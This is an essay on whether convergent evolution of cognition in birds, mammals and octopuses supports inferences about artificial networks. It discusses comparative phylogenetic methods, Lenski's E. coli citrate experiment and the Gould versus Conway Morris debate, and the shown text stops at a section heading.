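# Disanalogies between evolved animal brains and trained artificial networks

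## Why animal convergence is taken as evidence about AI

Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Octopuses and mammals each evolved camera-like eyes, and birds, bats and insects each evolved wings. Many biologists now consider complex cognition another example. It covers the abilities psychologists test for in animals, which are flexible problem solving, planning, tool use and learning abstract rules. Apes, crows and parrots have these abilities. Octopuses, whose ancestors split from those of vertebrates long before birds and mammals diverged, have at least some of them.

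Animal convergence interests people who study artificial intelligence because a single example of a mind is little to generalise from. If only mammals could plan and reason, nobody could tell which features of their brains were necessary for those abilities and which were accidents of ancestry. A second example that evolved separately helps to distinguish the two. And if evolution could produce the same abilities with quite different brains, perhaps engineers can produce them without a brain. How far that inference holds depends on which differences between evolved brains and artificial networks matter.

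### The crow and the chimpanzee

The best-studied comparison is between birds and mammals. A crow's brain weighs about 10 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, yet in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün described a bird with a brain that small as "doing pretty much the same" as the ape. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) collects the evidence behind that remark. Ravens will choose a tool or token over a small reward, then use or trade it the next day for something better. New Caledonian crows plan sequences of moves with several tools, keeping track of the ones they can't see. In a set of tests designed for primates, ravens did as well as orangutans and chimpanzees on everything except spatial skills.

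*Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) reviews evidence against the sceptics' earlier view that members of the crow family, most of which hide food and guard it from thieves, may be clever about hidden food and little else. Crows and ravens wait several minutes to swap one piece of food for a better one, about as long as macaques and chimpanzees wait in similar tasks. A carrion crow learned to match pairs of images by the relation between the items, a task on which apes have had mixed results. Güntürkün and Bugnyar also caution that two animals can behave alike without using the same mental mechanism.

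The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago, and the two groups' brains have since taken very different forms. Mammals have a neocortex, a sheet of neurons (nerve cells) in six layers that covers most of the forebrain. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, which anatomists in the first half of the twentieth century took to mean that birds acted mostly on reflex. Later work found layers and columns in the parts of the bird forebrain that handle the senses. But the region that functions like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, holding information in mind and applying rules to it, has no such layers. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose conclude that complex cognition does not require a layered cortex.

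Anatomists disagreed for decades, according to Quanta Magazine, about whether birds and mammals inherited similar brain circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains, found that they resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the supposedly matching structures grow from different regions, which pointed to separate origins.

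In February 2025 three studies in *Science* combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, marked neurons at their birth in chick, mouse and gecko embryos. They studied a circuit in which one set of neurons receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result out of the region. The adult circuits look alike, but the chick makes its receiving neurons first, while the mouse makes them later. The chick's main version of the circuit also grows from a different part of the embryo. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. They found that birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells,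 with the other groups, but that the excitatory neurons outside the hippocampal region have diverged. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the DNA that controls genes in each cell type and found that some excitatory neurons in birds still resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex.

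Birds and mammals have similar circuits, built from partly different cells at different times and places. Marco Grillo, a co-author of the first study, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The evidence is good, but it concerns sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos, which is narrower than the headlines about intelligence suggest. Nobody has yet made a similar comparison for planning in crows. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues think a shared origin is unlikely but grant that their methods cannot definitively rule it out.

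### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron collects electrical signals along its branches and, if their total is large enough, fires a pulse down a fibre towards other neurons. The signal crosses to the next cell at a junction called a synapse, usually through chemicals. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the next cell, and experience changes their strength. Animals store much of what they learn through these changes.

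Artificial networks began as a simplified picture of this. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, a history that Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) retells. A modern artificial unit is hardly more complicated. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total:

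output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also adjusts, and f is the rule. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and −1, b is zero, and the rule turns negative totals into zero, then the total is −2 and the unit outputs 0. The weights act roughly like synapses. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) calls such units "dramatic oversimplifications of real neurons", because the branches of a real neuron do a good deal of computing before the signals meet. An artificial network makes up for some of this with its number of weights, which is many billions in a large language model.

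Those weights start out random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them by gradient descent. The program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect that error, and then shifts all the weights together a little in the direction that most reduces it.

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict human text. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next piece. If that piece is "Paris", the error is about 1.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.1 if it gave it 0.9. Over trillions of such predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help it predict what people write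 next.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or fixing a program, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores the result. Training then shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Animals learn from rewards too, and the method's name comes from research on animal learning.

### From animals to networks

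Written out as steps, the inference from animals to artificial networks runs like this:

1. Complex cognition evolved at least twice, in birds and in mammals, from an ancestor that lacked it.
2. The brains behind it differ in layout, in many of their cells and in the way embryos build them.
3. When lineages reach the same ability separately and by different means, the cause probably lies in what they have in common: similar problems, a process that accumulates improvements, and the general powers of networks of connected cells.
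4. Artificial networks have these things in common with animals. They consist of connected units, an optimising process adjusts them, and their tasks overlap with those of animals.
5. So what convergence shows about cognition in animals probably holds for artificial networks as well.

Most of the problems are in the fourth step. The forum post *birds and mammals independently evolved intelligence* accepts the bird findings as evidence that general intelligence converges, but does not extend this to AI, which does not face the pressures that all animals face. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly cautions that people specify the architecture of an AI system and choose its training data. The conclusion is also vague, because "what convergence shows" can mean at least four things that need very different amounts of support.

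The weakest claim drawn from animal convergence is that complex cognition can run on artificial networks. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) uses the term "cognition thesis" for the general idea that cognition can emerge from many structurally distinct systems, and traces it from research on primates, birds and dolphins to the present interest in computers. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* (2021) counts the wiring differences between bird and mammal circuits as support for multiple realizability, the philosophical idea that different machinery can carry out the same function. But both circuits consist of living neurons, so the comparison shows that the layout of a brain can vary a great deal without showing that the substrate, the physical stuff a mind runs on, can vary too.

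A stronger claim is that an optimising process can reach complex cognition easily. An old argument holds that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should manage it before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined a flaw in this argument. Only intelligent beings ask the question, so they will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it failed to evolve on a billion others. Intelligence in crows avoids part of this problem, since humans could have existed to ask the question even if crows had never become intelligent. In a set of slides, Shulman used crows, octopuses and elephants to argue that no very improbable step separates early animals from that level of intelligence, while noting that nervous systems themselves have a shared and ancient origin. The animal evidence would be the same if an improbable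 step came earlier, or between crow-level and human intelligence. On the later step, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) suggests, only as a possibility, that human-like intelligence arose more than once among human relatives and that our species drove the others to extinction.

Then there is the claim of likeness, that artificial minds will represent and reason about the world as animals do. Here the birds are more impressive than their test scores alone would suggest. Güntürkün and colleagues report that young crows and their relatives pass through the same stages as children in learning that hidden objects still exist, and make the same mistakes on the way. They also list four features that clever birds and clever mammals seem to have evolved separately:

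- many neurons in the areas that link sensing to action
- a region that works like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply to those linking areas of dopamine, a chemical that carries feedback about successful actions
- short bursts of activity that hold items in working memory

Some researchers think features that evolved repeatedly may be hard to replace. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* compares the repeated evolution of eyes with findings that AI models of different designs, some trained on text and others also on video, organize their internal representations in similar ways.

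Even so, vertebrate brains do not always work alike. Some birds have superb memories, although birds lack several of the patterns of brain activity with which sleeping mammals consolidate memories. The two lineages evolved different ways to do the same thing despite sharing a body plan and 200 million years of earlier vertebrate history. *Cognition spaces* (2026) maps cells, brains, artificial agents and human–AI groups by how they organise information. Known systems form clusters on this map with large empty regions between them, and an artificial mind could fall in one of those regions.

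The packaging claim is that artificial cognition will arrive with motivation and affect (positive or negative states such as pain, pleasure and mood), as cognition seems to have done in animals. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that love, friendship and grief evolved separately in elephants, dolphins, whales and humans, as solutions to the problems of living closely with their own kind. Those animals are all mammals, so separate origins among them are weaker evidence than separate origins in a crow and an ape would be. The paper adds that we should expect AI to converge on the same feelings only if it faces the same problems.

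### When a difference matters

A list of differences between brains and networks proves nothing by itself, because any two things differ in countless ways. Birds have feathers and lay eggs, and aeroplanes don't, but these differences never weakened the inference from birds to the possibility of flying machines, because that inference depended on how air moves over a wing. The comparison doesn't support inferences about fuel, however. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a 2023 paper on what language models can teach about human language, points out that knowing how to build jets gives nobody a reason to think birds burn jet fuel.

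A difference undermines an analogy when the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. One way to check is to imagine learning about the difference first. Suppose someone already knows that artificial networks contain no dopamine, and then hears about the ravens that plan for the next day. This should raise their confidence that a network could plan about as much as it would have if they hadn't known about the dopamine. It should raise their confidence that a network would want anything by less, because dopamine is closely tied to reward in animals. A defender of packaging might reply that reinforcement learning also provides a feedback signal, and the relevant question would then be whether the two signals have the same function.

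Differences can also strengthen a conclusion. An engine delivers far more power than flight muscle, which is a reason to expect aeroplanes to carry heavier loads than birds. Likewise, engineers can choose a network's training problems and copy a finished network exactly, and both make cognition easier to reach than it was for evolution. A difference that weakens the inference removes a reason to believe something about AI, but gives no reason to believe the opposite.

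### What AI does at the end of 2026

Language models now work as agents that write and run programs, look things up and correct their own errors, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They became strong at mathematics earlier. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, which is gold-medal standard, and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose.

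Psychologists test animals for complex cognition by looking at what they can do, and by that standard artificial networks have it too. They can solve Olympiad problems, which are new to the contestants and require flexible reasoning with abstract rules. They can also complete long software jobs, which require planning and tool use.

The claim of possibility therefore no longer depends on evidence from animals, because the performance of AI systems supports it directly. The other three claims still depend on evidence from animals or from elsewhere. A gold-medal score in mathematics does not show how much of the progress towards that ability evolution and human writers had already made, whether a language model represents a number in anything like the way a crow does, or whether any state of the network is pleasant or unpleasant for it.

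## Birds, mammals and octopuses as independent cases

The claims of ease, likeness and packaging all gain support from repetition, so it matters how often complex cognition has evolved independently. A case is independent if the lineage neither inherited its complex cognition nor copied it from another lineage. Crows and chimpanzees count as two cases if their lizard-like common ancestor lacked complex cognition, whereas chimpanzees and bonobos count as one because they almost certainly inherited theirs from the same ancestral ape.

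### The candidates

The strongest candidates among birds are the crow family and the parrots. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* lists jays that plan for the future, grey parrots that form abstract concepts, and five species across the two groups that make or use tools. Among mammals, *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* reports that capuchin monkeys, elephants, and whales and dolphins separately evolved abilities much like those of apes, including a grasp of number. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* states that the neocortex of whales and dolphins expanded in a very different way from that of primates, apparently in response to similar social demands.

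Cephalopods, the molluscs that include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are another candidate. Octopuses solve problems and use tools, though most of their neurons are in their arms. Honeybees are a more doubtful candidate. They can learn rules such as "same" and "different" and apply them to things they haven't seen before, but there is much less evidence of planning and tool use in honeybees than in crows.

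How many cases this makes depends on the unit of counting:

| What counts as one case | Cases | With bees |
|---|---|---|
| All animals with neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Vertebrates; cephalopods | 2 | 3 |
| Birds; mammals; cephalopods | 3 | 4 |
| Crow family; parrots; apes; capuchins; whales and dolphins; elephants; cephalopods | 7 | 8 |
| Each of four abilities (problem solving, planning, tool use, abstract rules) in each of those lineages | up to 28 | up to 32 |

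The bottom row has the most impressive number, but its cases are the least independent, since crows use the same brain for planning and tool use. The seven lineages in the row above aren't fully separate either. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, assembled neuron counts for 251 species of mammals, birds and reptiles and worked out where on the family tree the number of neurons for a given brain size had changed. They found only four major shifts in more than 300 million years. These came with the first mammals, the first birds, the monkeys and apes, and the "core land birds", a group that includes songbirds, parrots, hawks, owls and falcons.

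Crows are songbirds, so crows and parrots inherited their densely packed brains from one ancestor. Apes and capuchins likewise share an inherited shift in their brains. The birds' common ancestry doesn't prove that crows and parrots also inherited planning or tool use, because hawks and owls have the same inheritance and haven't been shown to match their range of abilities. Parrots are perhaps best described as a partly independent case, because their abilities evolved separately from those of crows but built on a brain trait that both groups inherited.

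In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) deny that intelligence is one thing that evolved several times. They argue that researchers take a list of human abilities, look for them in other species and call whatever they find convergence. They point out that biologists ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows. In their view, an animal's thinking depends on its body. In one experiment they describe, people performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey, and how well each species anticipated the outcome depended on whether it had opposable thumbs.

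Barton and Barrett's objection weakens the claim of likeness, because two animals that reach the same result by different processes are poor evidence that a machine will share either process. It weakens the claim of ease less, because if selection has repeatedly produced animals that solve new problems, that matters to engineers whether or not the animals solve them in the same way.

### Why related species are not separate data points

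Comparing thousands of species does not avoid this argument about lineages, as Felsenstein (1985) explained in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. Suppose two species differ in both brain and body weight, and each gives rise to 100 nearly identical descendants. A sample of 50 of these 200 species will probably show a significant correlation between brain and body weight, although it contains only as much information as two independent points. Felsenstein also simulated a less extreme case, with 40 species in two groups of 20 moderately close relatives. Two traits that had evolved independently of each other came out as significantly correlated, because the 40 species were equivalent to closer to three independent points.

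Felsenstein's remedy, the method of independent contrasts, compares changes instead of species. It works like this:

1. Take two species that are each other's closest relatives on the tree and subtract one's value from the other's. The difference depends only on what happened after the two lineages split.
2. Divide the difference by the square root of the total length of the two branches, since longer branches allow more random change.
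3. Replace the pair with a weighted average of their values, and lengthen the branch below them slightly, because that average is only an estimate of the ancestor.
4. Repeat until one point is left.

Suppose species A and B score 12 and 10 on some measure, and C and D score 5 and 4. Each species has a branch of length 1, and each pair connects to the root by a branch of length 8. A and B differ by 2, and C and D differ by 1. Dividing these differences by √2 gives 1.4 and 0.7. The pairs average 11 and 4.5, a difference of 6.5. Each deep branch now has a length of 8.5, so the divisor is √17 and the result is 1.6. The large difference between the pairs is therefore about as surprising as the small one between A and B. Four species give three contrasts, and in general n species give n − 1.

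An exception is a trait that responds almost immediately to current conditions. Ancestry then no longer matters, and each species can count as an independent case. Felsenstein doubted that this happens often.

The method of independent contrasts assumes that traits drift in many small steps, so one big jump can make unrelated traits appear related. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, simulated two groups of species whose traits were unrelated, then added a single burst of change on the branch leading to one group. The larger the burst, the more often the method gave a significant relationship between the traits.

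Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn had drawn attention to the same weakness in tests on yes-or-no traits in 2015. As Uyeda and colleagues recount, their example was milk and middle-ear bones. All mammals have both, and both first appeared on the branch leading to mammals. A standard test treats this as strong evidence that the two traits evolved together for a reason, though it rests on a single coincidence. Uyeda and colleagues worked out why. In this situation the test statistic is approximately

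D = 2(ln T − ln t)

where t is the length of the branch on which both traits appeared and T is the total length of the tree. With t = 1 and T = 100, D is about 9.2. If researchers add more species until T reaches 1,000, D rises to about 13.8, even though they have found no new origin of either trait.

Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, attribute this result to the choice of alternative models rather than to the comparative approach itself. When they repeated it on 100 simulated trees, the model in which the traits are linked received 93 per cent of the support on average. The usual alternative requires each trait to evolve at the same rates over the whole tree, and the linked model is favoured partly because rates vary. When they added a model with varying rates but no link, support for the link fell drastically. Better models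 can therefore prevent a false positive, but a trait that evolved once is still only one independent case.

The same weakness affects attempts to work out what a clever brain needs. Güntürkün and colleagues list features that clever birds and clever mammals share, such as a dense supply of dopamine, but the list rests on only two independent origins, however many species have the features. Birds and mammals also separately evolved warm blood, and two cases are too few to tell whether cleverness depends on dopamine, warm blood or neither. Octopuses are clever but cold-blooded, so warm blood can't be a general requirement. A third independent origin like this provides more evidence than many more bird species would.

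### Three cases, ten cases and the failures

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number of independent cases. Suppose one hypothesis gives each lineage a 0.9 chance of evolving complex cognition, and a rival gives it a 0.3 chance. Each independent success is three times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, so three successes favour the first by 27 to 1, and ten favour it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. Someone who initially thought the first hypothesis a hundred times less likely than the second would still favour the second by about 4 to 1 after three successes, but would favour the first by nearly 600 to 1 after ten.

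Both figures depend on the assumption that researchers chose the lineages without knowing how they would turn out, but crows and octopuses are on the list because they are clever. Looking only for successes produces a list of successes whichever hypothesis is true, so the length of the list means little without the number of lineages searched. Uyeda and colleagues describe a similar bias in their own field, where biologists often choose traits to test because they already know that those traits distinguish a particular group.

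So the failures have to go in as well. A lineage that did not become clever has a probability of 0.1 on the first hypothesis and 0.7 on the second, which makes it evidence for the second by 7 to 1:

| Successes | Failures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 27 to 1 for the first hypothesis |
| 3 | 1 | about 4 to 1 for the first |
| 3 | 2 | about 2 to 1 for the second |
| 10 | 0 | 59,049 to 1 for the first |
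| 10 | 6 | about 2 to 1 for the second |

Two failures are enough to reverse the conclusion drawn from three successes, and six are enough if there are ten successes, but even six look easy to find. Kverková and colleagues detected no major shift in neuron numbers within the living reptiles, apart from birds, despite the reptiles' long history. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about half as many brain neurons as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs 4.5 grams. Nobody has found complex cognition in snails or clams, which are molluscs like the octopus.

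Failures are no more independent than successes, however. Kverková and colleagues suggest that neurons use too much energy for reptiles, which survive by saving it, and that warm blood relaxed this limit in birds and mammals. If that is right, lizards, snakes, turtles and crocodiles all have relatively few neurons for the same reason and count as roughly one failure. Neuron number is also only a rough guide to ability. *Convergent? Minds?* warns that a simple trait found in several groups may be the result of repeated losses, so biologists need to know what the ancestor was like before they can say that a lineage never evolved anything more complex.

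The animal record has too many doubtful cases to support a 0.9 chance that an arbitrary lineage will evolve complex cognition. But the claim that complex cognition is easy to reach may not need so high a chance. If 30 lineages each had an independent 0.1 chance, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. Complex cognition could therefore be rare among lineages and still easy to reach for a process that makes many attempts. The failures weaken the stronger claim that almost any optimising process, given time, will produce it.

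### The neuron as a shared inheritance

All the candidates so far, including bees, are bilaterians, the group of animals whose bodies have a left and a right side. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* says their neurons almost certainly have the same origin as those of cnidarians, the group that contains jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. According to *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net*, the two groups split more than 650 million years ago, yet their nervous systems still use very similar molecular machinery. So although crows, chimpanzees and octopuses evolved their abilities separately, they all inherited neurons, synapses and the basic chemistry that carries signals between cells.

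Comb jellies, transparent sea animals with nerves but no central brain, may be an exception. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, used electron microscopy to map the nerves of a young comb jelly in three dimensions. In most animals, neurons are separate cells that meet at synapses. The five neurons they traced in its nerve net shared a single continuous outer membrane and had no synapses between them.

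Comb jellies also have unusual neural chemistry. Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, notes that they have fewer of the genes that bilaterians use to build synapses, and that they seem to lack the small signalling molecules, such as serotonin, that other nervous systems rely on. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* adds that they make many neuropeptides (short protein-like signalling molecules) found in no other animals. Moroz has long argued from such differences that neurons evolved at least twice.

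The case partly depends on where comb jellies belong in the family tree. Comb jellies have neurons and sponges don't, so if comb jellies branched off first, either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges lost them. For most of the twentieth century, zoologists assumed that sponges branched off first. A genetic study in 2008 put comb jellies first, and *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* describes two decades of reversals since then, with no sign of a resolution. Recent studies of which genes sit together on chromosomes seemed to support comb jellies branching off first, but *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* questions the statistics behind that result.

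Settling the evolutionary tree wouldn't show whether neurons evolved more than once. Moroz and Kohn (2016), in *Independent origins of neurons and synapses*, favour separate origins but accept that either tree is compatible with either history. Burkhardt and colleagues are also cautious. They studied one species at an early stage of life, and they found ordinary synapses where the nerve net meets the cells that drive the swimming hairs. The net also has genes for about as many of the channels that produce electrical signals as other animals' neurons do. The fused net could have evolved independently, or it could be a heavily altered version of the first neurons.

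Even if neurons evolved separately in comb jellies, that would not help much with the question about AI. It would show that evolution can produce something like a neuron more than once, starting from living cells that already had membranes and ion channels. But nobody has reported planning or tool use in comb jellies, so every known animal with complex cognition would still have the bilaterian kind of neuron.

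### What one substrate can show

The difficulty with this can be stated exactly. Suppose a test of some ability gives each lineage a score, made up of three parts:

score = m + s + e

Here m is the average over all possible substrates, s is how far one substrate lies above or below that average, and e is how far one lineage lies above or below the average for its substrate. The typical size of e, written σ, measures how much lineages vary within a substrate. The typical size of s, written τ, measures how much substrates differ, and an inference from brains to chips depends on τ.

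Suppose ten lineages with neurons average 70 on the test and σ is 10. If substrates make no difference (τ = 0), then 70 is a good prediction for the average artificial network, with a typical error of 10/√10, or about 3 points. If τ is 20, the typical error is √(2 × 20² + 10²/10), or about 28 points. τ² is doubled because both the neurons and the chips may be unusual.

The ten scores can't distinguish between these situations. Every score contains the same value of s, so the spread of the scores can be used to estimate σ but not τ. Testing a thousand lineages would reduce the first error to 0.3 points and leave the second at 28. A single substrate gives only one average, but Felsenstein made a similar point about his two groups of species. Two averages always lie on a straight line, so they can't be used to test whether the line means anything.

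Information about τ must therefore come from elsewhere. One possible source is a theoretical argument, for instance that a chip can carry out any computation a neuron can. Another is evidence from a second substrate. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* suggests studying "synthetic minds", built from engineered networks or evolvable robots, as an alternative to comparing animals. Language models already provide scores from chips, but their training on human text makes it doubtful that they are an independent case.

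Defenders of the inference can reasonably reply that animal nervous systems do vary in a relevant way, which is their layout. Mammals have a layered neocortex, birds have clusters of neurons, and octopuses have a nervous system spread through eight arms. Kverková and colleagues found that monkeys and apes converged with core land birds on much the same relation between brain mass and neuron number, despite their different layouts. If layout made a large difference to what a brain can do, these animals should differ more in ability than they seem to.

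In the model, layout is a level between lineage and substrate, and animals provide at least three examples of it. These are enough for a rough estimate that layout matters little. Artificial networks differ from brains in layout as well as in material, so the animal evidence removes one reason for expecting them to fall short. Barton and Barrett would still object that similar performance need not mean similar thinking. They quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that the patterns of activity in which minds exist are "a lot less 'portable' than people often suppose". That is a reason to limit the reply to what brains can do, rather than how they represent the world. The reply also doesn't show whether living cells matter, because crows, apes and octopuses all have them and artificial networks don't.

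## A replay of evolution in bacteria, and whether intelligence was bound to appear

Biologists can rerun evolution in bacteria because bacteria breed quickly and survive freezing, but nobody can rerun the history of crows and apes to see whether they would evolve intelligence again. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain and let them evolve side by side. By 2021 the experiment had passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

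### Twelve flasks and one surprise

*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the daily routine. A researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations, and then run out of sugar. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample that can be revived years later. Because the populations started out genetically identical except for a harmless marker, live in the same conditions, and never exchange genes, any difference that develops between them begins with chance.

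The twelve populations evolved in mostly the same ways. Lenski (2017) reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that after 50,000 generations, a typical population's fitness, measured in competition with the ancestor, had risen by about 70 per cent, while any two populations typically differed by only a few per cent. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth on glucose, and lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose. At least three genes changed in every population, although the exact mutations usually differed.

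The flasks also contain about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present because it can't bring it into the cell, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the flasks. By then, each had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every one-letter change to its DNA to have occurred many times.

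In January 2003 one flask turned cloudy. Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the new flask was cloudy too. Tests confirmed that the bacteria belonged to the original line and were living on citrate. Blount and Lenski's group found a few weak citrate users in older frozen samples, as far back as generation 31,500.

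### The replays

The long wait had two plausible explanations. The ability might depend on a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or on earlier mutations that first had to accumulate in that population. The frozen samples made it possible to test this. If one rare mutation was enough, bacteria from every period should have the same tiny chance of evolving the ability again, whereas if earlier mutations mattered, bacteria from later periods should have a better chance.

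Blount and colleagues ran three experiments. In one, they restarted populations from twelve points in the line's history and let them evolve in flasks for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread huge numbers of cells on plates with citrate as the food and waited more than six weeks for colonies to appear.

| Experiment | Replays from before generation 20,000 | Citrate users | Replays from generation 20,000 or later | Citrate users |
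|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flasks | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Plates, smaller test | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| Plates, larger test | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

The population's history had raised the odds of evolving the ability to use citrate, but only from too small to measure to very small. Across the experiments, more than 8 trillion cells of the ancestral strain produced no citrate users, and the later bacteria produced them in only 17 of 2,360 attempts.

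Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) explained the genetic change in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. In the successful line, a stretch of DNA was duplicated, placing a copy of the gene beside a switch that stays on. At least two earlier mutations had prepared the way. The new ability was at first so weak that it gave almost no benefit, and it became useful only after the bacteria acquired more copies of the rearranged stretch.

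Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) add in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that a lineage had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition in the flask subsided. After 30 years, still only one of the twelve populations had evolved this ability.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the value of a convergence

Lenski designed his experiment to test an idea that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989). Gould believed that evolution is contingent. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* opens with his definition, under which an outcome is contingent if it depends on an unpredictable sequence of earlier states, and a major change to any of them would have altered it. Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" and playing it again a million times, and wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo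 sapiens* would ever evolve again" (quoted in Blount, Lenski and Losos, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, 2018).

Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from fossils and living species. He thinks natural selection leaves organisms so few good designs that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence is the large number of convergences. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (Conway Morris, 2010) extends the list to microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms that separated very early, each evolved a rotating motor for swimming, and both include species that evolved to live in near-boiling water or saturated brine.

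The two positions are less opposed than they sound. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that "contingent" can mean either that an event was unlikely or that it depended on something else. A mutation may be useless without an earlier one and almost certain to spread after it. The evolution of citrate use was both unlikely and dependent on earlier mutations. Larger cells evolved twelve times, so they were predictable, at least for descendants of that strain in those flasks.

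In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues found that overall fitness repeats more reliably than the traits behind it, and traits more reliably than mutations. Close relatives also tend to evolve alike, while distant ones more often solve the same problem differently. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both live by pulling grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers drill with their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger. Conway Morris can point to the shared way of feeding, and Gould to the different anatomy. Such cases support the claim of ease, which is about whether lineages reach the same ability, more than the claim of likeness, which is about whether they do it by the same means.

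Where the lineages started also matters. The philosopher Russell Powell has argued that a convergence is good evidence against contingency only if it doesn't result from developmental machinery that the lineages inherited from a common ancestor. Blount makes a similar point with sticklebacks, small fish that colonised lakes in western Canada from the sea. In several lakes they split into two forms, one feeding on the bottom and the other in open water. This happened only in a small part of the fish's range, apparently in the lakes that the sea flooded twice, which let in a second wave of fish. Selection seems to have made the split predictable once the second wave arrived, but that wave depended on an accidental flood.

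By this standard, birds and mammals are weaker evidence than they first appear, since both started with a vertebrate brain. Octopuses are stronger evidence, but only about what tends to happen once animals have neurons.

Many lineages have evolved tool use, problem solving and the ability to follow another's gaze, but only one has built radio telescopes. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills and colleagues, notes that anthropologists struggle to find any single trait behind human technology that other animals lack entirely, so the difference might be one of degree. But if technological intelligence is as easy to evolve as the intelligence of crows and octopuses, why is there only one known example? The bacteria are an uncomfortable parallel, because every population kept improving but only one evolved the ability to use citrate.

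### Why our own existence tells us so little

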